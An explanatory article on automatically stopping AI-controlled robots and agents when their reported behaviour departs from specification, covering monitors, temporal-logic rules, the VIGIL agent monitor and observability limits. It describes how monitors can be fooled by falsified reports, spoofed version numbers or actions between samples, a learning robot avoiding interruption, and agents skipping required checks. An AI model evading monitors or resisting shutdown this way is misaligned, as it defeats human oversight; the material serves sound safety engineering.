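# Automatic shutdown of AI-controlled devices when their reported behaviour departs from what was specified

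## How an automatic stop based on device reports works

AI systems now partly or wholly control many robots, vehicles and household appliances, and many of these devices continuously send data about their own operation to whoever runs them. An automatic stop based on device reports uses a separate component to compare this data with what the device should be doing. If the two differ by too much, the component halts the AI, or the whole device, without anyone having to notice the problem first.

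A hypothetical company runs 10,000 delivery robots on city pavements. Each robot sends one report a second, day and night, so the fleet produces 864 million reports a day. The company has set a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk. (Real machines go slightly faster. Starship says its delivery robots travel at about 6.4 km/h, or 1.8 m/s.) A program called the monitor checks each report against the limit. When a robot reports 1.9 m/s, the monitor sends it a stop command. The robot brakes and stands still until a member of staff has investigated.

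The same five steps occur in any device with this safeguard. An *expected-behaviour specification* sets out what the device may do; here it is a single speed limit. The device sends a *status report*, or telemetry, that includes its speed, motor current, position and software version. The *monitor* compares the report with the specification and flags any large enough difference as a *deviation*. It then *trips*, or triggers the stop, and the device goes into its *safe state*, the condition in which it poses the least danger. For a pavement robot that usually means standing still with the brakes on, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, warns that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous when a robot is balancing or bearing a load.

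Engineers call the middle of this loop runtime monitoring. According to the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a monitor takes in events from a system, compares them with the expected behaviour and, if they differ, writes a log entry, alerts the user or triggers a remedy. *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors* (2021) gives an example in which a robot's battery must never fall below 20%. Whenever the control software requested the battery level, an add-on copied the request and the reply to the monitor. When the researchers manually set the level to 10%, the monitor entered its failure state. The test was modest, with one rule and one induced fault, but it shows that the monitor reacted to the number it received and would have reacted the same way if that number had been wrong.

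A speed limit alone gives a designer too little to build from. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks that each monitored condition also come with a signal and its update rate, a rule for deciding that the condition no longer holds, a response with a deadline, and someone with the authority to resolve the event. For the speeding robot that might be: wheel speed, once a second; any report above 1.5 m/s; a standstill within one second of the trip; the supervisor on duty. (A rule this strict would also stop healthy robots on a single bad reading.)

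### Other ways of stopping a machine

Machines had stopping devices long before they had AI. What separates them is the thing that sets each one off.

| Stopping device | What it senses | Who or what decides | The robot at 1.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop button | Nothing | The person who presses it | Stops if a bystander notices and reaches the button |
| Dead man's switch | An operator's grip, weight or attached cord | The switch, once the operator lets go | Drives on, since it has no operator aboard |
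| Watchdog timer | The absence of a regular signal from the software | The timer, when it runs out | Drives on, since its software still resets the timer |
| Remote disable command | Nothing | An owner, maker or official at a distance | Stops if someone on duty notices |
| Automatic stop on device reports | The content of the reports | The monitor, by a rule that people set in advance | Stops after the next report |

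An automatic stop based on device reports can fail in the same way as a dead man's switch. In 2003 a train driver south of Sydney died of a heart attack at the controls, and his slumped body kept the pedal down, so the switch did not stop the train. The pedal sensed pressure, which normally indicates an alert driver. Similarly, a monitor that receives only reported speeds will not stop a robot that reports a permitted 1.4 m/s while moving at 1.9 m/s.

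Designers can combine these mechanisms. *Information Processing Apparatus And Non-transitory Computer Readable Medium Storing Program* (Tokuchi, 2020), a patent application for Fuji Xerox, describes AI in devices from rice cookers to cars that sends a record of its activities to a network of computers. Like a monitor, those computers use the records to check whether the AI is working normally. Like a watchdog, the apparatus stops or deletes the AI if it loses its connection to the network. The patent application is not evidence that anyone has made the system work.

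### Where the monitor sits

The monitor can run on the robot, on the company's server, or on a gateway between them, such as a small computer at the depot that a few dozen robots connect through.

Where the monitor runs makes a large difference to how soon the robot stops. Serve Robotics, another maker of delivery robots, designs its machines to brake at roughly 0.5 g, according to *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* by its head of safety (Streeter, 2026). At that rate, a robot travelling at 1.9 m/s needs about 0.4 m to stop. But if it starts to speed just after sending a report, it covers 1.9 m in the full second before the next one. It covers another 0.4 m if the report to the server and the returning command take 0.2 seconds in total. Including braking, it stops about 2.6 m after the speeding began. A monitor inside the robot that reads the wheel sensor a hundred times a second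 would stop it in about 0.4 m. A gateway saves part of the 0.2 seconds but none of the one-second wait, unless the robot reports to it more often.

The server can detect fleet-wide problems better than a monitor inside a single robot can. If 300 robots begin to slightly exceed the speed limit within an hour of the same software update, each robot's monitor detects only its own small excess, while the server receives all 300 reports and can link them to the update. Local monitors can also check rules about a whole system without central collection. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* describes a method by Bauer and Falcone that splits such a rule into smaller rules for many local monitors, which they illustrated on a train's braking system.

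The monitor's possible locations are harder to rank by independence from the AI. A monitor on a server shares no hardware with the robot, so a crash or intrusion in the robot leaves it intact, but it depends entirely on what the robot sends, as does a monitor on a gateway. A monitor in the robot can read a sensor directly, but if it runs on the same processor as the AI, one failure may disable both, so it needs its own chip and its own line to the brakes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly says that the AI model should have no direct way to override local force and collision protection, and that this protection must keep working when remote services do not.

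In practice, a fleet needs monitors in more than one place, with fast, simple limits checked on the robot and slower patterns detected on the server. Streeter describes a roughly similar arrangement at Serve, where a rule-based guardrail on the robot keeps the learned driving software within defined limits and trained people supervise remotely. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for how often the guardrail acts.

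### What the stop switches off, and what made the robot speed

"Stop" can mean switching off one AI function, the whole AI system or the whole device. In the delivery robot, the monitor might disable only the learned component that chooses the speed and set a fixed slow speed instead, while the AI keeps steering and recognising pedestrians. It might switch off the AI altogether and hand control to a *fallback controller*, a simpler, verified program that drives the robot to the kerb and parks it. Or it might cut the motors and apply the brakes.

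The middle option has a long history, which *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) traces to the Simplex architecture, in which a high-assurance controller can override a more capable but less verified one. The *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives the user a switch that shuts down only the AI component. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) automates the switch for computer networks. A trusted monitor checks the AI system's actions for hazards and passes control to a trusted system when it finds one.

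Designs differ on what should happen after the monitor intervenes. In the network architecture, the monitor gives control back once the AI has recovered. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor for robots controlled by a large language model. It checks conditions before and after every action, halts on any violation and then rejects all further actions, so the AI that plans the robot's movements cannot override the halt. For a machine among pedestrians, the lasting halt looks like the better default, because the monitor can establish that the speed has returned to normal but not why it rose.

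The same report of 1.9 m/s can have different causes. The hardware may be faulty. For example, a worn brake may have let the robot speed up on a slope, or the wheel sensor may read high when the robot was never speeding. An intruder or a faulty update may have changed the speed limit stored in the robot's software. Or everything may work as built, but the AI chooses an action nobody wanted, for instance because its training rewarded quick deliveries and speeding gets the parcel there sooner.

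The monitor can trip without identifying the cause, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that uncertainty about the type of fault is no reason to let a high-risk action continue. But the cause determines which kind of stop will work. Handing over to the fallback controller works if the AI made an unwanted choice. It does little for a worn brake, because the fallback controller has to use the same brake. If someone has altered the software, they may also have altered the fallback controller and the reports, and then only a stop through separate hardware is dependable. When the cause is unknown, stopping the whole device is the cautious choice wherever standing still is safe.

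### From emergency stops to the "red button"

The oldest related safeguard is the industrial emergency stop, which halts a machine as quickly as possible, even if that damages it. Designers wire the button as a normally closed circuit so that a broken wire stops the machine instead of disabling the button. For the same reason, a missing status report is cause for alarm. The button still needs a person to recognise the danger, but most amusement rides have a computer that can apply the emergency stop when the ride leaves its operating limits. This is the same five-step loop, without AI.

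In 2016, the AI researchers Orseau and Armstrong raised a different concern about the button in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They asked whether a machine that learns from rewards might learn to avoid interruption. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Outdoor work then earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, even though carrying boxes in is more important.

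Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, and not as an event in the world from which it learns. The robot acts on a mixture of two policies (rules for choosing actions):

π′ = θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

Here π is the policy the robot has learned, and π_INT is the interruption policy, such as "stop all motion". I is a number from 0 to 1 that represents whether the situation calls for an interruption. θ is the maximum probability of an interruption, and it rises towards 1 over time so that early interruptions do not keep the robot from exploring. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning, a standard learning method, still learns the best behaviour for the uninterrupted task. Sarsa, a similar method, needs a simple modification to do the same.

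Orseau and Armstrong studied how a learning machine responds to a stop switch, usually one operated by a human, although headlines such as the World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* suggested that the work was about building the switch. Their mathematics also allows an automatic trigger. The paper mentions a robot on the verge of a cliff, and the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, spoke of "human or automatic overseers". Orseau and Armstrong leave open how the system recognises the cliff. In their formula, the monitor would supply the value of I.

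### Devices and data centres

The "kill switch" returned to public debate in 2026, mostly in connection with large AI models that run in data centres. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), for example, is a bill about halting such models and ending users' access to them. These models are much harder to stop than a robot. In KPBS's *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* (2026), cognitive scientist Ben Bergen points out that factory machinery stands in one place on one power source, while a model may run in data centres around the world. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut the electricity fast enough. Officials would first have to find the hardware, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after the grid connection failed.

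In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026), Hall reported a proposal by Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, to build a keep-alive signal into data-centre chips, so that a chip stops working if no message arrives from the authorities each minute. This large-scale watchdog would let the authorities halt the chips, but it would not test whether the model is behaving as it should.

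A delivery robot has one body, one battery and a known position, and cutting the power to its motors stops them from driving it, whatever the AI computes. Most of its behaviour can also be measured in quantities such as speed, which a specification can limit, whereas a model's harmful act may be a piece of text or code with no such quantity to check. This difference between robots and models is smaller if the robots' AI runs on the company's server, because the model keeps running and steering the other 9,999 robots after one robot's motors are cut. If the company shuts down the model instead, all 10,000 robots lose control at once, some of them halfway across a road, so each needs an onboard fallback controller to get it out of the way.

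## Specifying what the device should do

A speed limit is about the simplest specification a monitor can use, but a delivery robot can obey it while driving in circles all day at 1.4 m/s with its parcel lid open. To catch this, the specification has to describe more of what the robot should be doing, and each way of describing it misses different faults.

### Ranges and allow-lists

A specification usually sets a fixed range for each number the device reports and a list of permitted values for anything else. The engineers who build the device can write both, because they know what its motor and battery tolerate. For the delivery robot, they might allow a motor current of up to 15 amperes and a list of twelve commands. The monitor checks each report separately, so the check is fast and easy to audit, and it catches a current of 40 amperes or an unknown command. But this kind of specification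 cannot express a rule such as "the lid may open only after the recipient has entered the code", because that rule depends on an earlier report.

An allow-list can also cover the device's network connections, and there the maker is well placed to write it. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, define a file format for this purpose, also known as RFC 8520. One of their examples is a light bulb that needs to reach a single online service, through which its owner's phone controls it, and has no use for a printer or a news site. The maker publishes the list on a web server. When the bulb joins a network, it sends the file's address. A program on the network then fetches the file, checks its signature and sets the nearest switch or router to block every connection that is not on the list. (Local name lookups and clock synchronisation stay open by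 default.)

For the delivery robot, the list might contain the company's server, a map service and the update server. If an intruder made the robot send its camera images elsewhere while it was on the depot's network, the router would block the connection, whatever the robot reported about itself. But Lear and colleagues exclude devices with very broad communication patterns, so the approach would not cover a robot whose AI looks things up on the open web. They also call the maker's entries "not directives, but suggestions", which the local network administrator may ignore. And the list only restricts which systems the robot communicates with, so a harmful command from the company's own server would get through.

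### State machines

A *state machine* adds the order of events to the specification. It lists the states the robot can be in, such as loading, driving, waiting at a kerb and handing over, and the permitted moves between them. The monitor keeps track of the current state and checks whether each reported event is a permitted move from it. If the robot may enter "handing over" only from "parked at the address", the monitor flags a lid that unlocks while the robot is driving, even though speed, current and position are all in range. The software engineers who designed the robot's control program will often write the state machine too, which is convenient but means that a misunderstanding of theirs can end up in both the program and the state machine.

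Ordinary state machines do not track time, so a robot that waits at a kerb for nine hours has made no forbidden move. State machines also grow quickly, since a rule that depends on ten separate yes-or-no conditions may need as many as 1,024 states (2¹⁰).

### Rules about time

Engineers can express time limits in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for quantities that vary over time. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, a survey focused on automated driving, list it among the languages that monitors usually adopt. It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually", with optional time limits, to ordinary comparisons. In this notation the speed limit is

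G (v ≤ 1.5)

where G means "always" and v is the speed in metres per second.

The logic can produce a score as well as a yes or no. Suppose the robot reports 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 m/s. The margin at each report is the limit minus the speed, and because the rule must hold at every report, its score is the smallest margin:

min(1.5 − 1.2, 1.5 − 1.4, 1.5 − 1.6) = min(0.3, 0.1, −0.1) = −0.1

A negative score means the robot broke the rule, and its size is the most by which the robot exceeded the limit. A shrinking positive score can serve as an early warning, as at the second report here, when the margin was only 0.1. The minimum doesn't reflect duration, so one report of 1.6 m/s and an hour at 1.6 m/s both score −0.1.

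A response rule with a deadline takes one more operator. "If an obstacle is within 2 m, slow below 0.3 m/s within 1 s" becomes

G (d < 2 → F[0,1] v < 0.3)

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres and F[0,1] means "at some moment in the next second". To score it, the monitor treats "if A, then B" as "either not A, or B" and takes the larger of the two scores. For "at some moment" it takes the largest margin in the period. Suppose the robot reports an obstacle at 1.5 m while moving at 1.2 m/s and, a second later, a speed of 0.2 m/s. The speed margins are 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9 and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, of which the larger is 0.1. "No obstacle within 2 m" scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The larger of −0.5 and 0.1 is 0.1, so the robot kept the rule at that moment. If it had slowed only to 0.4 m/s, the score would have been −0.1. (One of these numbers is in metres and the other in metres per second,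 so in practice engineers would rescale them before comparing.)

The formula has a mistake that is easy to miss. It requires the robot to drop below 0.3 m/s at some moment in each second, so a robot that repeatedly brakes for an instant and then speeds up again satisfies it all the way to the obstacle. A better rule would also require the robot to stay below 0.3 m/s until the obstacle is more than 2 m away. Mistakes like this are the main reason such rules need a specialist to write them and someone else to test them on recorded drives.

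Signal temporal logic also has limits that careful writing cannot overcome. It covers only quantities that appear in the reports. Its standard form cannot store a value for later comparison, so it cannot directly express "the parcel handed over is the one that was loaded".

### What a monitor that can only stop things can enforce

A monitor that can only halt a device cannot enforce some rules, whatever language an engineer writes them in. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterises exactly which rules a mechanism can enforce by watching a system run. If the mechanism can only halt the system, every violation of the rule must show in a finite record of what the system has done. Logicians call such rules safety properties. "Speed never exceeds 1.5 m/s" is one, because no later report can undo the violation shown by a single report of 1.6 m/s.

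No finite record can prove that a robot has broken the rule "the robot eventually delivers the parcel", so the rule is not a safety property. A robot that has stood at the kerb for three days may still deliver on the fourth, and stopping it would only guarantee that the parcel does not arrive. If the company adds a deadline of two hours, a finite record can show that the robot missed it, but stopping the robot still does not deliver the parcel. The "never" rules in the specification do not ensure delivery either, because a robot can obey all of them by never leaving the depot.

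Stopping the robot satisfies the obstacle rule if it happens early enough, because a stopped robot is moving at less than 0.3 m/s. With the braking of roughly 0.5 g that Serve designs for, slowing from 1.5 to 0.3 m/s takes about a quarter of a second, so the brakes must engage within three-quarters of a second of the obstacle coming within 2 m. A monitor on the server cannot guarantee this because it receives only one report a second.

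Waiting for a violation to begin can also be too late because the device may have no safe action left. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that much of the work on enforcement changes a system's behaviour only once the observed record would start to violate the specification, which may not guarantee safety for self-learning systems. A robot at the top of an icy ramp, for example, may be within every limit but unable to stay within them. The survey describes *shields*, which use a model of the surroundings to work out in advance which actions could lead to a violation, and then block those actions or replace them with safe ones. The guarantee depends on the model, so a shield would keep the robot off the ramp only if the model included the ice.

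*More Enforceable Security Policies* extends Schneider's analysis to monitors that can suppress or insert actions without ending the program. Such a monitor could lock the lid before letting the robot drive off. Someone still has to decide in advance what the monitor should insert, and a simple monitor cannot supply the action "deliver the parcel".

### Baselines learned from normal operation

The company can record several weeks of ordinary deliveries instead of writing a rule, and let a program learn which readings usually occur together. A statistical detector then measures how far each new report lies from that pattern. Engineers still have a large influence on the specification because they choose the robots, weeks and weather the program learns from.

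A learned baseline can represent relations that no one would have thought to write down, such as the motor current to expect for a given speed, slope and load. If a worn bearing makes one robot draw 20% more current than usual on the same hill, comparison with the baseline reveals it, while a fixed limit of 15 amperes may not. But the baseline cannot show whether a behaviour is acceptable. The first snowfall of winter makes every robot's readings unusual, which may be harmless. If the robots have always cut across a cycle lane to save time, the baseline includes that as normal. The baseline therefore works better as an addition to written limits than as a substitute for them.

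### Why nobody can write "is a pedestrian" as a formula

The rules so far concern quantities that a sensor can measure. The robot's AI also has to recognise pedestrians, but no rule like "v ≤ 1.5" defines a pedestrian. A person may be sitting, pushing a pram, half hidden behind a van or wearing a costume, and no list of conditions on pixel brightness covers all of these cases and excludes statues. Cheng and colleagues note that engineers therefore commonly treat labelled data as the specification. The engineers collect many images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and the network learns to reproduce the marks.

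A specification made of examples leaves open what the device should do in situations that fall between them. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, consider dividing the possible surroundings by *n* yes-or-no features, such as rain or dusk, and sampling from each combination. That gives 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 features. They add that a trained network may not even reproduce the examples it learned from.

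Engineers can write formulas for some properties of such a network. One that Rueß and Burton discuss is *resilience*. If x is an image and x′ differs from it by less than a small amount ε, the network should give the same answer for both:

d(x, x′) < ε implies N(x′) = N(x)

Here N is the network and d measures the difference between two images. The property is worth checking because tiny changes to an image can alter a network's answer. But a network that labels every image "empty pavement" also satisfies it, because resilience requires only that the answer be stable, even if it is wrong.

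Other monitors compare new inputs with the training data. Cheng and colleagues describe one that stores the patterns of active and inactive neurons that the training images produced, and rejects the network's decision when a new image produces a pattern outside that set. This can reveal that the robot has encountered something unfamiliar, but not whether there is a person in the image.

### Constraining what the AI may do

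The common workaround is to leave the learned component without a full specification and write rules around it. Some rules constrain its actions. Whatever the AI concludes about the scene, for example, the robot may not exceed 1.5 m/s. Others constrain the operating conditions, perhaps to mapped pavements, daylight and dry weather. In the version that Rueß and Burton describe, engineers define a *safety envelope*, the set S of situations that they know to be safe, and require that the controller never leads out of it:

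C(S) ⊆ S

where C(S) is the set of situations that the controller's actions can produce from S. For a delivery robot, S might contain every situation in which it can still brake before touching anything.

The most serious problem is that the rules often depend on the component they are meant to constrain. The obstacle rule, for example, uses the distance d. If the camera software computes d and overlooks a child in a dark coat, the robot reports a clear path and scores very well on the rule. A distance sensor that registers any solid object, without having to recognise it, greatly reduces this problem. It does not prevent harmful behaviour that stays within the limits, such as parking across a wheelchair ramp.

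Rare combinations of conditions are a further problem, because engineers cannot exclude conditions they have not thought of. Rueß and Burton cite the fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car, none of which is remarkable alone. They conclude that restricting an AI until traditional methods can handle it works only for a rather small class of systems and does not adequately support autonomy and self-learning. A slow robot that can nearly always stop safely is a reasonable candidate for that class, much more so than a car on a motorway.

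### Turning written instructions into rules

Many instructions for AI systems exist only as ordinary prose. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that turns such prose into enforceable rules. They worked with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, and the *skills* that companies publish for them. A skill packages instructions, scripts and tools for one kind of task. Its documentation often contains rules, such as asking for confirmation before deleting anything, but usually nothing enforces them.

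The monitor, VIGIL, runs outside the agent and records each tool call as an event with an action, its inputs, its result and whether it succeeded. A language model translates the skill's documentation into rules in a small formal language, using only actions and values that appear in the record. Conventional software then does all the checking, without the language model. It rejects any rule that does not fit the record, and a logic solver tests whether the events so far, together with the call the agent is about to make, break any remaining rule. If they do, VIGIL blocks the call and identifies the event at fault.

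The language can connect two events through the same value, which standard signal temporal logic cannot. In one recorded run, an agent processed dashcam video to pick out moving objects for a vehicle's planning software. It first estimated the camera's own motion, and the rules required a check of that estimate before any later step used it. In simplified notation:

always ( use(x) → earlier ( check(x) ) )

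The agent skipped the check and used the estimate. It did check the final output, which was in the correct format, so each step looked fine on its own. Only a monitor that followed estimate x through the record could detect the skipped check.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 runs that they had labelled by hand, 72 with a violation and 80 without. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, which check each action as the agent proposes it, and with a language model that read the whole record.

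| System | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 acceptable runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |

VIGIL's headline figures come only from these 152 runs. It caught 69 of 72 violations, a recall of 95.8%, and 69 of its 77 alarms were correct, a precision of 89.6%. The other 8 were false alarms, exactly 10% of the acceptable runs, although the paper's abstract gives a rate below 10%. Progent's 47 false alarms illustrate the trouble with allow-lists, because all of them were harmless calls missing from the list.

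The results on the labelled runs probably overstate how well all four systems would perform in use. Li and colleagues kept a violation only if they could identify both the broken rule and the responsible events in the record, and they discarded ambiguous cases. Nearly half of the runs contained a violation, and precision would be much lower in a fleet where faults are rare. For robots, the more relevant comparison may be their test on SafeAgentBench, a set of tasks for AI agents that control physical actions. In that test, VIGIL caught 94.4% of violations and AgentSpec caught 93.1%, but AgentSpec raised slightly fewer false alarms. Most violations in that set are visible in a single action, so following the whole record helped little.

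In the second study, which was closer to real use, Li and colleagues ran 216 tasks with skills published by companies and open-source projects, replacing outside programs with harmless stand-ins. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 (77%) as violations. They don't report how many violations it missed, so recall can't be calculated for this study, and the 95.8% can't be assumed to apply.

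Some of the confirmed violations exposed defects in the specification. The documentation for an NVIDIA skill set no limit on retries, so the agent kept submitting jobs to a cluster of expensive processors after evaluations had failed. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. In a Cloudflare skill, an example in the documentation broke the skill's own rule about handling secrets. Stopping the agent in such cases halts the behaviour, but someone still has to correct the documentation.

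The errors on the labelled runs are relevant to robots too. In one miss, the agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The rules required a check between those two steps, but VIGIL recorded the script as a single call, without the steps inside it. In one false alarm, the language model dropped the word "bulk" when translating a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. A company that uses a language model to translate its robots' safety manual would need a person to compare each formula with the original sentence.

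It would also need to do the translation in advance. VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run, with about 4 seconds spent on the language model and 0.27 on the solver. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 6.6 m during the full run and 0.4 m while the solver is running.

### Combining monitors that use different rule languages

No single language suits every rule, so a device may need several monitors. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, October 2026) presents a way to connect them. Each monitor receives only the events and fields it needs, in its own format. The framework translates the monitors' different verdicts into a common set, such as permit, reject, inconclusive and error, and a shared policy determines the response.

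Ferrando tested two monitors on a simulated software agent that repairs computer systems and reports on the incident. One used temporal rules, permitting a repair only if someone had approved it within the last six steps and the agent had saved a checkpoint within the last three. The other was an ordinary program that checked where a report was going and whether its text contained a secret key. Across seven scripted scenarios, the agent made 34 requests, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. When the framework blocked any request that either monitor rejected, it stopped all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones.

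Ferrando designed the requests to fit the rules, so the result shows that the two monitors complement each other but does not predict an error rate in service. If any one monitor can stop the device, the false stops from all the monitors also add up.

More generally, the paper gives an exact condition on what a monitor needs to receive. A monitor cannot always decide correctly if two histories look identical to it but call for different decisions. In a second test, the agent had approval to report on incident A and tried to report on incident B. The monitor let that report through when it did not receive the incident labels, and it blocked both legitimate reports when it did not receive the approvals.

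Filtering can change the meaning of a rule without changing its text. "Within the last six steps" counts only the steps that reach the monitor, so dropping routine events makes an old approval look recent. Similarly, if a gateway began forwarding only every tenth report from the delivery robots to save data, a rule that allowed five reports for a response would allow fifty seconds instead of five.

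### Matching the specification to the software

A specification describes a particular version of a device. Suppose the company raises the speed limit from 1.5 to 1.8 m/s and updates all 10,000 robots overnight, but doesn't update the monitor. In the morning, robots that are working as intended begin to trip. If the company updates the monitor first, a robot with the old software can exceed its limit by up to 0.3 m/s without tripping. A learned baseline is even more sensitive to updates, since one that only makes braking smoother changes the pattern of motor current across the whole fleet.

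Companies usually update a fleet in stages, so for several days the monitor needs both the old and new specifications. It can use the software version in each status report to choose the right one. Engineers then have to release and test the software and specification together, and withdraw both if the update fails. Rules can also refer to versions directly. In VIGIL's second study, a published skill from the data company Databricks required the agent to stop if its command-line tool was older than version 0.292.0. The agent's version check did not return a matching result, but the agent continued anyway.

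Matching a specification to a device's software version can be awkward, as RFC 8520 shows. The maker's file carries the date of its last update and can name the firmware and software versions it applies to. But some devices carry the file's address in a built-in certificate, which is hard to change after manufacture. If the maker can update such a device but not the address, the standard forbids naming a version in the file, because the entry would soon be wrong. In a draft amendment, *Authorized update to MUD URLs*, Richardson, Pan and Lear (2024) propose listing acceptable replacement addresses in the file itself.

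Devices can instead send the address in an ordinary unsigned message, which a firmware update can change. As Richardson (2020) noted in an earlier draft, well-targeted malware could change it too. A delivery robot's version number has the same weakness. If the monitor selects the specification by the reported version, an intruder can make the robot report whichever version has the loosest limits. The company can reduce this risk by checking the reported version against its own record of the updates it sent to each robot.

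Software that keeps learning while in use is harder to handle, because its behaviour changes without a new version number. Rueß and Burton argue that the safety envelope must also adapt continuously, and they concede that engineers still know very little about how to construct such envelopes systematically. A specification that adapts automatically can miss gradual changes. If the robots pass pedestrians a centimetre closer each week and the monitor relearns its baseline weekly, each new baseline includes the latest distance as normal. After a year the gap has shrunk by about half a metre, and the monitor has reported no deviation. For the delivery fleet, it is safer to let the AI learn on the company's computers, then freeze the result and release it as a numbered version with its own specification. The written limits, such as the minimum distance from a pedestrian, should change only when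 a person decides to change them.

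## What the device reports and how missing reports are handled

Checking the delivery robot's obstacle rule requires its distance to the obstacle, and checking the lid rule requires a record of the recipient's code. If the robot reports only its speed, neither rule can be checked.

### The layers of a status report

A status report can draw on six layers of the device.

| Layer | Example from the delivery robot | What it can reveal |
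|---|---|---|
| Physical readings | Wheel speed, position, motor current | What the body is doing, whatever the software intended |
| Commands to motors and brakes | "Drive at 1.4 m/s" | What the controller is trying to do |
| The AI's inputs and outputs | A camera image and the result "no pedestrian" | Why the controller chose that command |
| Software and model version | Version 4.2 | Which specification applies |
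| Network activity | Addresses contacted, packets per second | An intruder, or data going to strangers |
| Computing load | Processor use, memory use, response time | A stuck program, or one that should not be running |

Industry has already standardised much of what devices report about their physical state. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), from the German car industry association VDA, defines the messages between transport robots and the software that directs them. The status message includes velocity, battery level, active errors and any emergency stop. It also has a field for whether the robot knows where it is. If that field is false, the reported position is unreliable and the robot must not continue driving automatically. VDA says the document is not a safety standard.

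The AI layer is harder to use. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies and articles and found that accuracy, the most direct measure, requires correct answers that are often unavailable while a system is running. The robot's monitor, for example, has no record of whether a pedestrian was really in the picture. Monitors therefore use substitutes, such as a change in the input data, a drop in the model's confidence or disagreement with a second model.

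A deviation can be obvious in one layer and absent from another. Suppose the AI commands 1.9 m/s for ten seconds and 1.2 m/s the rest of the time. The 1.9 m/s command exceeds the 1.5 m/s limit. But if the report contains only the robot's position averaged over each minute, the monitor has to estimate the speed from how much that average changes from one minute to the next. The ten fast seconds add at most 7 m to the 72 m the robot would otherwise cover in a minute, so the estimate is at most 79 ÷ 60, or about 1.3 m/s, which is within the limit.

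A fault can also show up in the wheel speed but not in the AI's commands. For example, a worn brake might let the robot roll downhill at 1.9 m/s while the AI commands 1.4 m/s. A monitor that receives both speeds can compare them, and a difference suggests a hardware fault.

### Behaviours that no monitor can tell apart

Engineers call a quantity observable if the available measurements are enough to work it out. Where they are not enough, a better monitor does not help, as in Ferrando's test without the incident labels. Let *a* and *b* be two behaviours, R(*a*) and R(*b*) the complete series of reports they produce, and M any function of the reports:

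if R(*a*) = R(*b*), then M(R(*a*)) = M(R(*b*))

So if *a* is dangerous and *b* is harmless, any monitor, whether a large neural network or a single speed limit, must either miss a fault or cause a false stop.

A robot that reports only its wheel speed sends the same 1.4 m/s whether it is on the pavement or in the middle of the road. Reporting its position too distinguishes the two cases, but only if the position is accurate enough. With an error of 3 m, the robot can still send the same report from the pavement and from the road beside it.

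*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) works out this limit for physical systems that linear equations describe. An attack is undetectable if

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t)

where y is the measurement at time t, x₁ and x₂ are starting states, and u is the attacker's input, which is zero in normal operation. Because the starting states may differ, the attacker only has to imitate some normal run, which need not be the one that would otherwise have happened. In this setting, injecting test signals into the system does not improve on passive monitoring. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) treats genuine failures as a special case of attacks, so the same limit applies to a fault that nobody intended.

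The 2012 paper also distinguishes between measurements that match at sampled moments and those that match at all times. A monitor that checks each sampled moment separately would miss an attack whose measurements match only at those moments, though continuous measurement might reveal it. If a robot reports once a second, the monitor has no measurements from the time between reports.

### What happens between reports

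Suppose the robot reports 1.4 m/s at noon and again one second later. From 0.3 to 0.7 seconds after noon, a software error makes it lunge forward at 2.5 m/s. It covers a metre in those 0.4 seconds, enough to hit someone's ankles, but both reports are within the limit. If lunges like this start at random moments, 60% of them fall wholly between two reports. (Exact positions would show that the robot covered 1.84 m in that second, but satellite positioning is usually too inaccurate for this.)

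Adding a field for the highest speed since the last report would catch every such lunge. The robot would read its wheel sensor a hundred times a second, keep the highest value, send it with the next report and then reset the maximum. The report at one second past noon would then contain a current speed of 1.4 m/s and a maximum of 2.5 m/s. The monitor would receive it too late to prevent that lunge but might prevent the next one. But a single faulty sensor reading would also always reach the monitor. Reporting the time spent above the limit too would help distinguish a 0.4-second lunge from a 0.01-second glitch.

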